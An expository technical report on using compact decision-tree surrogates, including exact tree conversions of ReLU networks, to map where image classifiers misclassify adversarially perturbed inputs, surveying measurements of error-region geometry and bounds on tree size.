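# Compact interpretable surrogate models for locating where neural networks fail under adversarial inputs

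## Neural networks, adversarial inputs and surrogate models

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as images or loan applications, into a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. A network that does well on new test data can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ones it classifies correctly. A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that approximates the network so that a person can study what the network does. This report is about whether a surrogate small enough to read can also show where adversarial examples lie among all possible inputs.

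### How a ReLU network divides up its inputs

A neural network classifier takes as input a list of n numbers, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses. The network computes m scores from the list, one for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A digit recogniser, for example, computes ten scores.

The network turns its input into scores by alternating affine and non-linear steps. An affine step multiplies the list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b, giving Wx + b. A very common non-linear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces each number z with max(0, z), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Each number treated this way belongs to one neuron. A ReLU network is a stack of these steps that ends in an affine one. Without the ReLUs, the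 whole stack would reduce to a single affine function, because applying one affine function after another gives an affine function.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two inputs, x and y, and computes |x − y|. The first affine step produces the pair (x − y, y − x), ReLU sets the negative member to zero, and the last step adds the two. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), then (1, 0), then 1. The network computes x − y where x > y and y − x where x < y, so its only kink is along the line x = y.

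Larger networks behave in the same way, with more pieces. A neuron is "active" if the value entering its ReLU is positive. If we fix which neurons are active, each ReLU just multiplies its value by one or zero, so the whole network reduces to one affine function. The condition for a first-layer neuron to be active is a linear inequality in the network's input. Once the first-layer states are fixed, the values entering the second layer's ReLUs are also affine in the input, so their conditions are linear inequalities too, and the same holds for each later layer. The inputs that share a pattern of active neurons are therefore defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron, a flat-sided region that may be unbounded. Every input has exactly one pattern, so these polyhedra tile the input space without gaps or overlaps.

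Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. If the first two neurons in each layer are active and the third is not, the inequalities for that activation pattern reduce to x > 0 and y > x, and the network outputs −x on that wedge.

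A linear region is a part of the input space on which a ReLU network computes one affine function, but Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature. Some are based on patterns of active neurons, others only on the function computed, and some require regions to be connected or convex. The small network with the wedge has three to seven regions depending on the definition, so region counts from different papers may not be comparable.

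Within a linear region of a ReLU classifier, the difference between any two class scores is affine, so the boundary between two classes is flat there. The inputs that the network misclassifies inside a box around an image therefore form a finite collection of flat-sided pieces. In principle, this gives the network's errors in the box an exact finite description, though not necessarily a short one.

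### Adversarial examples and ε-robustness

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988, and attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently found that an attacker who can inspect a model can use its gradients to compute damaging changes to an input efficiently. Szegedy's group showed that this worked on deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

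A definition has to say how small the change must be, and in what sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes the measure of distance and the radius part of the definition itself. The usual measure in work on exact surrogates is the largest change to any single coordinate, which mathematicians write ‖y − x‖∞. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, use it as follows. Take an input x that the network classifies correctly. An ε-adversarial example for x is an input y such that

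‖y − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and the network assigns y to a different class from x.

If no such y exists, the network is ε-robust around x. This property depends on both the network and the input, so the same network can be robust around one image but not around another.

In MNIST, for example, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Setting ε = 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to one hundredth of the full range. On the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, that is two levels up or down, which is too small to notice. This limit rules out shifting the digit sideways by a pixel or adding a stroke, since either would change some pixels by nearly the full range. But all 784 pixels can change at once and independently. Even for an all-black image, where each pixel can only stay the same or get one or two levels lighter, there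 are 3^784 permitted images, or about 10^374.

Small changes to many input coordinates can add up to a large change in a network's output. Within one linear region, the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's is w·x + c. An attacker who moves each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction reduces that gap by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. If those absolute values average 0.5 over 784 pixels, ε = 0.01 reduces the gap by 3.9.

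There are too many permitted images to search exhaustively. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the usual workaround. Researchers define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no adversarial change exists within the radius (commonly 8/255, about 0.03, for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR datasets). They estimate it by running several strong attack programs and counting an image as robust if all of them fail. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because the attacks can miss an adversarial change that exists. NIST describes a history of published defences that later, stronger attacks broke.

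The ε-box is also a convenience for proving theorems, but real attackers need not stay inside it. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

### Why a region is worth more than a list

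An attack program returns one adversarial image at a time. A formal verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs. Schlüter and colleagues complain that when the proof fails, the verifier offers no diagnostic information beyond "individual witness traces", meaning single counterexamples.

A developer who has a thousand such images cannot tell from the images alone whether they come from one fault or a thousand separate ones, how far each fault extends, or which pixels it depends on. If the developer retrains the network and it classifies all thousand correctly, it may still err on inputs very close to each of them. An error region is a connected set of inputs, or a set described by one rule, on which the network errs. A description of an error region would let the developer tell how far the fault extends, whether two failures belong together, and whether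 a repair has removed the fault or only moved it.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduces PARADE, a method for finding whole regions of adversarial images rather than single points. PARADE draws a box around adversarial images found by ordinary attacks, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the same wrong class. If the proof fails, PARADE shrinks the box, narrowing each pixel's range by a separately chosen amount, and tries again. On a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, it found a box containing roughly 10^573 adversarial images in about two minutes.

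The shrinking step tends to fix a few of a box's pixels at single values and let most of the others vary widely. This hints at which pixels the error depends on, although the procedure is greedy and another box might fix different ones. But a box in the space of CIFAR-10 images is a list of 3,072 intervals, one for each colour value, and an engineer won't learn much by reading it. Compact models are of interest because a region is only useful for debugging if its description is short.

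### Two meanings of "surrogate", and two kinds of surrogate model

The word "surrogate" causes some confusion because security researchers also use it for a network that an attacker may train to imitate one they cannot inspect. The attacker crafts adversarial examples against the imitation and then tries them on the original, where they often work. NIST uses both "substitute" and "surrogate" for this imitation. The attacker does not need to understand it, whereas a surrogate model in the explanatory sense is meant for people to read.

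An explanatory surrogate and an attacker's substitute model can be built in much the same way. In *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) fitted a shallow decision tree to a credit classifier near one applicant's data, to show an insurer which of the applicant's statements to check for fraud. For comparison, they used an attacker's substitute model. Both are trained on the original model's outputs for queried inputs, but they differ in purpose and readability. From here on, "surrogate model" means the explanatory kind.

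How do we get one? Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task as choosing, from some class of readable models, the model g that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g).

Here h is the original model, L measures how badly g disagrees with it, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Most surrogates trade agreement against simplicity in this way. To build one, a practitioner samples inputs, records the network's outputs or errors, and fits a small tree or a set of rules to them. Vidal and Ferry call this kind of fitted surrogate "empirical". Building it requires only query access to the network, and the practitioner can cap its size in advance. Its accuracy is not guaranteed away from the sampled inputs.

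An exact, or "faithful", surrogate is computed from the network's weights and gives the same output as the network on every input it covers. For the network that computes |x − y|, an exact surrogate can test whether x ≥ y, then return x − y if so and y − x if not. Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, builds trees of this kind from the linear regions of much larger networks. The Dortmund group he belonged to calls its version a typed affine decision structure (TADS). The argument for exactness, which Vidal and Ferry take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that an approximate surrogate adds another possible source of error between the user and the model. The drawback is that an exact surrogate needs a branch for every distinction the network makes, including any that nobody cares about.

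A surrogate can also match the network exactly on part of the input space and not cover the rest. This suits the search for adversarial examples, since only the ε-box around an image matters.

### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how well a fitted surrogate matches the network. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the two agree. For a related measure based on squared differences between predicted probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows that the overall score is an average of the scores in separate regions, with each region weighted by how often inputs are drawn from it, so rarely sampled regions have little effect on it. If a network errs on 1% of the inputs in some box, a "surrogate" that always gives the correct class agrees with the network on 99% of those inputs but misses every error.

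High fidelity to a network also does not guarantee accuracy on real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that matched a network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained on that data. This is a concern for most uses of surrogates, but it is closer to what is wanted when locating errors, because a surrogate that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them from the developer.

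### Principal component analysis

Exact trees grow quickly with the number of input dimensions, and 784 dimensions is already far too many for all but very small networks. Researchers therefore often reduce the dimensions first, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

PCA first subtracts the average data point from every point, which centres the data on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the data spread out most, written as a vector of length one. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. On MNIST, each component is a list of 784 numbers and can be displayed as an image.

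To project a centred data point onto a component, we multiply the two coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. This gives one number per component, and the first k numbers form a short code for the point. To reconstruct the point, we multiply each of the first k components by its number, add the results, and add back the average. For example, suppose the data are two-dimensional and the first component is (0.8, 0.6). The centred point (4, 2) projects to 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and multiplying the component by 4.4 gives (3.52, 2.64). This reconstruction uses one number instead of two and is a distance of 0.8 from the centred point.

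Among linear methods of this form, PCA gives the smallest total squared reconstruction error on the data used to compute it. Nolte and colleagues show MNIST digits that remain recognisable when PCA rebuilds them from only 16 numbers. But PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, without using the network, so it may discard a direction that changes the network's prediction.

### Kinds of evidence

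Several kinds of evidence bear on whether compact surrogates can locate adversarial inputs, and they are poor substitutes for one another. Measurements on trained networks can show whether adversarial inputs fill connected regions or are scattered, but only for the networks and datasets measured. Only a proof can establish that a box contains no adversarial examples. A proof that an exact tree exists doesn't show whether anyone could build or read it, so experiments are needed to measure tree sizes, running times and error counts. Most of these experiments use small networks. Even an exact, small tree that is quick to compute might not help an engineer fix the network. Only practical use can settle whether it does, through case reports, repairs that hold up on new inputs, and studies of people working with the explanations.

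## Measurements of where adversarial inputs lie

A surrogate model can describe a network's errors briefly only if adversarial examples fill sizeable regions. A ReLU network's errors always form flat-sided pieces, but these could be tiny and scattered, and the surrogate would then need a separate entry for each. Researchers have tested for sizeable regions in trained networks by following paths through the input space and measuring distances to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score.

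### Whether classification regions are connected

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examines whether the inputs that a network assigns to one class form a single connected set. The test checks points along the straight line between two inputs with the same predicted label. If any point has a different label, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it into the class by the smallest change it can find if it is outside, and repeats the procedure between the midpoint and each of the two inputs. It stops when every sampled point on the path has the original label.

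The test used CaffeNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, and 1,000 pairs of endpoints in each of three set-ups. One endpoint was always an ordinary image. The other was a second ordinary image from the same class, an image from a different class that an attack had altered so that the network assigned it to the first image's class, or random noise altered to get that same classification. The algorithm found a path every time. The class regions were not convex, however. A random mixture of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

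The pairs with an attacked image are the most relevant here. If an attack makes the network label a cat "dog", the result suggests that the altered cat lies in the same connected region as real dogs, not in a separate pocket. The network's decision boundary therefore marks only one side of the error region. The other side is where the images start to show actual dogs, and the network's weights don't record where that is. This is one reason to work inside a small ε-box, where the correct label doesn't change.

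Two adversarial examples could be connected through the whole input space and still lie in separate pieces within the box, because the path between them may run far outside it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, similarly note that points connected in three dimensions may be disconnected in a two-dimensional slice. They counted same-label regions along line segments between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, for three network architectures and various training settings. Within each architecture, the average count had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test error. Counts on slices are therefore informative about a network, but a slice (including the Fashion-MNIST slices used with exact trees) can contain more pieces than the full space.

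Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the test from paths to loops. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop, using the path method of Fawzi's group, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stays in the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tried, 1,000 on each of six ImageNet classifiers that included convolutional networks and transformers. To check that the procedure could fail, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It failed to fill loops around holes with a radius of at least half a grey level per pixel, as it should, but missed holes of half that radius or smaller.

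On CIFAR-100, all 2,000 loops were filled in trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 were filled in networks with random weights. This suggests that training simplifies the regions, but the random networks' scores had to be adjusted to get a usable variety of predictions, and that adjustment may account for some of the difference.

Neither test can rule out small pockets of error. In three or more dimensions, a path or a surface can go around a ball of misclassified inputs, and both procedures make this more likely by moving off-label points back into the class. The evidence against isolated pockets comes from the attacked images that Fawzi's group connected, and it covers only one network and the errors that their attack found.

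### The shape of the boundary near an image

Even a connected region could have a very crumpled boundary. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues took the function F that gives the difference between two class scores, so that the boundary is where F = 0. At a boundary point z, the curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and ∇F is its gradient. A value of zero means that the boundary is flat in that direction. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so for such a network curvature has to be understood as how much the pieces tilt relative to each other over a short distance.

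In two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, the decision boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few, measured at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curved directions were partly the same for different images. A 200-dimensional subspace S of the 3,072-dimensional input space was extracted from the most curved directions at 100 training images. The boundary near new images was also strongly curved along the leading directions of S. Noise inside S changed LeNet's predictions far more often than equally large noise at right angles to S.

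They then projected several kinds of vector onto S. A random vector kept 0.25 of its length, close to the √(200/3072) ≈ 0.26 expected by chance. Adversarial perturbations kept 0.64 for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, so S captures much more of them than of a random vector. S still misses part of them, since 0.64 of the length is only 41% of the squared length.

If the boundary near an image is almost flat, a single linear inequality may be a compact surrogate for much of the nearby error region. However, that inequality will usually give a weight to every pixel, which makes it hard to read even though the formula is short. A tree that tests one pixel at a time would be easier to read, but it would need many tests to approximate a slanted boundary.

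### How many directions lead to an error

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates the size of error regions by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes to an image each cause an error. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the image, a change of length r reaches it when the cosine of the angle between the change and the shortest route is at least D/r. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so at most (r/D)² perpendicular directions can reach the boundary. The paper proves that this number is achievable when rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of input dimensions. An attacker who can make a change three times as long as the distance to the boundary therefore has nine perpendicular directions to choose from.

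*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a similar construction for the largest-coordinate distance used in ε-boxes. It produces k perpendicular directions, each with 1/√k of the best possible alignment with the signs of the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions per image on a fully connected MNIST network, with changes of length up to 5. About 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time. Convolutional networks had an average of 15 adversarial directions, of which about two also fooled a second network.

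These numbers are for errors quite far from the image. The longest change allowed in an MNIST box with ε = 0.01 has length 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, so a change of length 5 is about 18 times as long. By the formula above, a flat boundary gives 44 directions whenever the attacker's budget is about 6.6 times the distance to the boundary. A high count may therefore be due more to a large budget than to the network itself.

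*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) also reports a technical problem with these counts. Tramèr's group clipped pixel values to the permitted range after computing the perpendicular vectors, and clipping changes a vector's direction. When Paiton and colleagues applied the method to 100 MNIST images, no two clipped vectors were still exactly perpendicular. The counts of 44 and 25 are therefore unreliable as estimates of dimension, although the networks did misclassify the clipped images that were recorded as fooling them.

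Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser that searches for the shortest change that causes an error while staying within the pixel limits, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. They applied it to 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two large architectures, each trained both normally and adversarially (with adversarial examples added to the training data). For every image, the optimiser found 50 directions and then stopped, so 50 is not a measured dimension.

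The boundary was close in many of these directions. A change of length 0.25, or about one grey level per colour value, made a normally trained ResNet-50 misclassify 98 of the 100 images along the closest direction and 89 along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance to the boundary mostly grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, although sometimes the boundary was much further away between the original directions than along them. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated, contrary to an early hypothesis by Szegedy's group.

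This is the strongest evidence so far that errors near an image fill large regions, but 100 rays sample a 50-dimensional space very thinly. A ray that crosses the boundary shows where an error begins, but not how far it extends or whether it connects to the error on the next ray. Paiton and colleagues also excluded crossings beyond the valid pixel range, so in some subspaces the distances reported for the normally trained network cover as few as 40% of the sampled directions.

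The network may also misclassify inputs around one image into several different classes, and adversarial training usually increased the number of these classes. A surrogate that predicts which wrong class the network outputs would then need several leaves to cover the region around a single image.

On MNIST, which many small-network experiments use, the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of 500 test images. A change of length 2 along the closest direction reduced the normally trained network's accuracy to 1.8%, but a change of the same length along the tenth direction left it at 93.6%. Errors thus seem to lie in far fewer directions near MNIST digits than near CIFAR-10 photographs, and results about error regions may not carry over from one dataset to the other.

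Paiton and colleagues also remeasured curvature, using a formula that they argue corrects mistakes in earlier work. Their networks used a smooth alternative to ReLU, which had little effect on accuracy. The boundary was more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, which supports the link that Fawzi's group found between curvature and vulnerability. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the inputs.

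The boundary also moves during ordinary training. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked its average distance from 1,000 training and 1,000 test images for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance jumped after the first pass through the training data, then declined even while test accuracy was still improving. They measured distance with an attack program, which gives only upper bounds, so the trend could partly reflect the attack getting better at finding nearby points on the boundary. If the trend is real, a map of a network's error regions becomes outdated when training continues.

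### Perturbations shared across inputs

A developer would like one description to cover the failures around many images, and there is some evidence that this is possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that fools a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, and whenever the current perturbation fails on one, it adds the smallest extra change that works and then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. They used 10,000 ImageNet training images and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 out of 255. The resulting perturbations changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. (These figures count changed labels, so they include some images that the network already had wrong.)

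In a collection of the shortest adversarial perturbations for many images, most lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed CaffeNet's label on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole input space, which has more than 150,000 dimensions.

A single universal perturbation does not fully describe the fault. Running the algorithm with the images in a different order produced perturbations that also worked but were nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of labels, compared with 94% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80%.

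The evidence on how much different networks share is less clear. Perturbations computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. But *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that, for most images, the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular. These findings are compatible because a perturbation can push an input across a network's decision boundary without closely following that network's gradient. Still, a surrogate of one network may be a poor guide to another network's errors.

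### Adversarial examples and the data manifold

Researchers often assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, called the data manifold. A common claim is that adversarial perturbations point mostly at right angles to this surface. The projections onto the vulnerable subspace S fit this claim, because the networks were most sensitive in directions along which images differ little. The difference between two random images kept only 0.10 of its length in S for LeNet and 0.09 for NiN, well below the 0.25 expected by chance.

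Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found a similar pattern with PCA. They computed each image's coefficient for every principal component and divided it by its typical spread in the training data. Adversarial images had unusually variable coefficients for the last components, those along which the data vary least. They used this variability as a detection score. With a one-step attack, adversarial images scored higher than clean ones 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. With an iterative attack, the rate was 100% on MNIST and about 92–93% on the other two.

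They also tried to evade their own detector with an attack that had to keep this variability normal. It failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, but a failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. Their measurement that one-step adversarial images on MNIST were more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average clean image also looks odd.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the MNIST signal to the pixels at the border of the image. These pixels are black in nearly every digit, so the directions that involve them have almost no variance. The detector divides by this small spread, so an attack that brightens the border even slightly produces a very large value. The detector was therefore relying on a peculiarity of MNIST and of attacks that were not designed to leave the border unchanged.

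Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, three of them based on PCA, using a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together, and defeated all ten. They also found adversarial examples that stay within the leading principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, so errors exist there even if ordinary attacks usually end up elsewhere.

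*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that unconstrained attacks produced examples that leave the data manifold, but that attacks confined to an approximation of the manifold also succeeded. The paper argues that robustness to these on-manifold examples is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. On this view, on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes that lie close to a correctly classified image, and a developer might care more about them than about faint noise that no camera would produce. How close these examples are to the true manifold depends on the quality of the approximation.

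An attack that minimises the size of a change will tend to leave the data manifold if the nearest boundary is off it. The typical direction of adversarial perturbations therefore shows where the nearest errors are, but gives little information about where the rest are. Any errors a developer finds by searching only the leading principal components are real, but finding none would not show that the image is safe from smaller changes in other directions.

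## Proofs that a ReLU network equals a decision tree, and how large the tree is

Rewriting a network as a decision tree is one way to describe its error regions exactly. Every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree whose tests are linear inequalities and whose leaves are affine functions or classes. The proof is short and shows how to build the tree. But the tree can be very large, because the number of leaves can double with every neuron.

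### Building the tree

Schlüter and colleagues build the tree by symbolic execution, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on variables instead of numbers and follows every branch the program could take. The procedure keeps two records for each branch. One is an affine function α(x) = Wx + b, which expresses the current values inside the network in terms of the original input x. The other is the path condition, a list of the inequalities that an input must satisfy to reach this point. At the start, α(x) = x and the list is empty. The procedure then goes through the network step by step:

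- At an affine step with matrix W′ and constant b′, α(x) becomes W′Wx + W′b + b′, which is still affine in x.
- At the ReLU of neuron i, the branch splits in two. Where the i-th entry of α(x) is positive, the neuron is on and α stays the same. Elsewhere the neuron is off, and the i-th entry of α becomes zero. Each new branch adds its own inequality, written in terms of the original input, to the path condition.
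- At the end of the network, α becomes the leaf.

A classifier also needs an argmax step, which picks the class with the highest score. Schlüter adds this step to the tree by comparing the first two scores, then the winner with the third score, and so on, with ties going to the class that comes first. At a leaf all the scores are affine functions of x, so each comparison is one more linear inequality. With ten classes, every path gets nine extra tests, and one leaf can become up to 2⁹ = 512 leaves. A ReLU network can't perform this step because its output varies continuously with x, whereas class labels change abruptly.

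### The tree for |x₁ − x₂|

The network that computes |x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has two hidden neurons, which gives four on/off patterns.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | none, since x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁ contradict each other | – |
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | only the line x₁ = x₂ | 0 |

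The full tree first tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0. Both branches then test whether x₂ − x₁ > 0, so the tree has three tests and four leaves. After a "yes" to the first test, the answer to the second is always "no", so we can replace the second test with the leaf x₁ − x₂. After a "no", the second test only separates the inputs with x₂ > x₁ from the line x₁ = x₂. The output on that line is zero, which equals x₂ − x₁ there, so the leaf x₂ − x₁ can serve for both. The simplified tree has one test and returns x₁ − x₂ if x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ otherwise.

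Schlüter and colleagues count a neuron as on when the value entering it is exactly zero. Under that convention, off/off is the impossible pattern and on/on occurs only on the line, but the network's outputs don't change.

To get a classifier that returns class 1 when |x₁ − x₂| is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise, we add one test at each of the two leaves, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 at one and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5 at the other. The resulting tree has three tests and four leaves, and its two class 0 leaves together cover a diagonal strip. In a TADS, several paths can end in the same node, so it needs only two leaves for this classifier.

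### The equivalence theorem and arithmetic on trees

The theorem of Schlüter and colleagues states that if t is a tree built from a ReLU network N in this way, with or without simplifications that preserve its output, then

N(x) = t(x) for every x in ℝⁿ.

The proof follows the network and the symbolic procedure step by step on the same arbitrary input. After each step, the input satisfies the path condition of exactly one branch, and that branch's α, evaluated at the input, equals the network's values at that step. There are three cases to check, an affine step, a neuron that is on and a neuron that is off, and each follows directly from the rules above. The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding in an actual program could shift a boundary slightly.

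TADS add a way to calculate with whole trees. To add two trees, we put a copy of the second under every leaf of the first and sum the two affine functions at the end of each path. Each path of the new tree combines the conditions of one path from each original. Subtraction works the same way. Composition feeds the output of one tree into another. It also copies the second tree under each leaf α of the first, but replaces the variable in the copied tests and leaves with α(x). We can therefore build a network's tree layer by layer from tiny trees, using one with a single leaf for each affine step and one with a single test for each ReLU. Any of these operations on two trees can produce a tree as large as the product of their sizes.

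The difference of two networks is then itself a tree. If it is zero everywhere, the networks compute the same function. If not, its non-zero leaves show where they differ and by how much. A developer who only cares about differences larger than some tolerance ε can compute

ReLU(t₁ − t₂ − ε) + ReLU(t₂ − t₁ − ε),

which is zero wherever the two trees are within ε of each other.

Schlüter and colleagues built a difference tree for two small networks trained to approximate "exclusive or" on the unit square, a task that fixes the output only at the four corners. The difference tree was about twice the size of the original trees, far below the worst case. The networks' outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. When the outputs were converted to classes at a threshold of 0.5, however, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed along the borders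 between the classes. Comparing trees with classes at their leaves is therefore better suited to finding classification errors, because a large difference in outputs need not change the class.

Comparing a network's tree with a tree for the correct answer gives the error regions. Schlüter and colleagues did this using the rule |x₁ − x₂| ≥ 0.5 as the correct answer. Most tasks have no known formula for the correct answer. But inside a small ε-box around an image, the correct answer is a single class, so every leaf labeled with another class is part of an error region.

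TADS have no standard form, so two TADS for the same function can look quite different, and checking whether they agree requires subtracting one from the other. The binary decision diagrams that engineers use to check circuits get their standard form by testing the variables in a fixed order. In a TADS, the tests for later neurons depend on the results of earlier ones, and Schlüter and colleagues estimate that a fixed order would typically make the size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

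### Related constructions

Several groups have arrived at similar trees. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier approaches. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave an exact algorithm and a simpler approximate one for fully connected ReLU classifiers. Aytekin (2022) aimed to show that any neural network has an equivalent tree, and covered feedforward, convolutional and single-layer recurrent networks for classification and regression. In the view of Monke and colleagues, earlier work either lacked a practical implementation or had mathematical gaps, such as leaving out the constants b.

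Their own method, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. All neurons in a hidden layer must use the same activation function, which must be continuous and made of finitely many straight pieces. A function with r pieces gives an r-way split, so ReLU, which has two, gives a two-way split. For such networks the tree is exact. A smooth function such as tanh has to be approximated by straight pieces, which makes the tree approximate and much larger. The last layer's activation function can have any shape, because RENTT leaves it out of the tree and applies it to the value at the leaf.

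Convolutions cause no difficulty in principle, because a convolution is an affine step whose matrix is mostly zeros. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, becomes a series of comparisons between the values. For a patch of four, RENTT compares every pair, which takes six comparisons. Schlüter splits the four values into two pairs, compares the values in each pair, and then compares the two larger values, which takes three.

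Schlüter's later version, the AffTree, is a binary tree with affine tests and affine leaves. He derives it from a small programming language in which he expresses convolutions, max pooling, shortcut connections between layers and recurrent networks of fixed length. AffTrees can also represent functions with jumps, which RENTT's continuity condition rules out. Neither method gives an exact tree for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Schlüter points out that the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, can be replaced by argmax at the end of a classifier but not so easily inside a transformer's attention layers.

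### How many leaves the tree needs

A network with N hidden ReLU neurons has at most 2^N on/off patterns. That is about 10¹² patterns for 40 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100, so the worst-case tree is too large to build even for networks that are tiny by current standards.

The number of leaves needed can be far smaller. The six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues, which outputs −x on the wedge where x > 0 and y > x, has 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur, and the network computes only three different affine functions, 0, −x and −y. A tree with four leaves can represent it. The tree first tests whether x > 0. If so, it returns −x when y > x and −y otherwise. If not, it returns 0 when y > 0 and −y otherwise. Three leaves would be too few because the inputs that reach a leaf always form a convex set. The inputs with output −y do not, so they need two leaves.

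For the first hidden layer, classical geometry gives a sharper limit than 2^N. Each neuron cuts the input space along a flat surface, and m such cuts in n dimensions produce at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

full-dimensional pieces, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Ten neurons with two inputs give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces, compared with 1,024 patterns. But if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^m and the limit doesn't help. With 784 pixels and 100 first-layer neurons, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns occur somewhere in the input space as long as the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. No method of removing impossible patterns can shrink that part of the tree, unless the user first restricts the inputs to a smaller set or to fewer dimensions.

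Depth can also force the tree to be large, even with a single input. Schlüter describes a layer that computes a zigzag,

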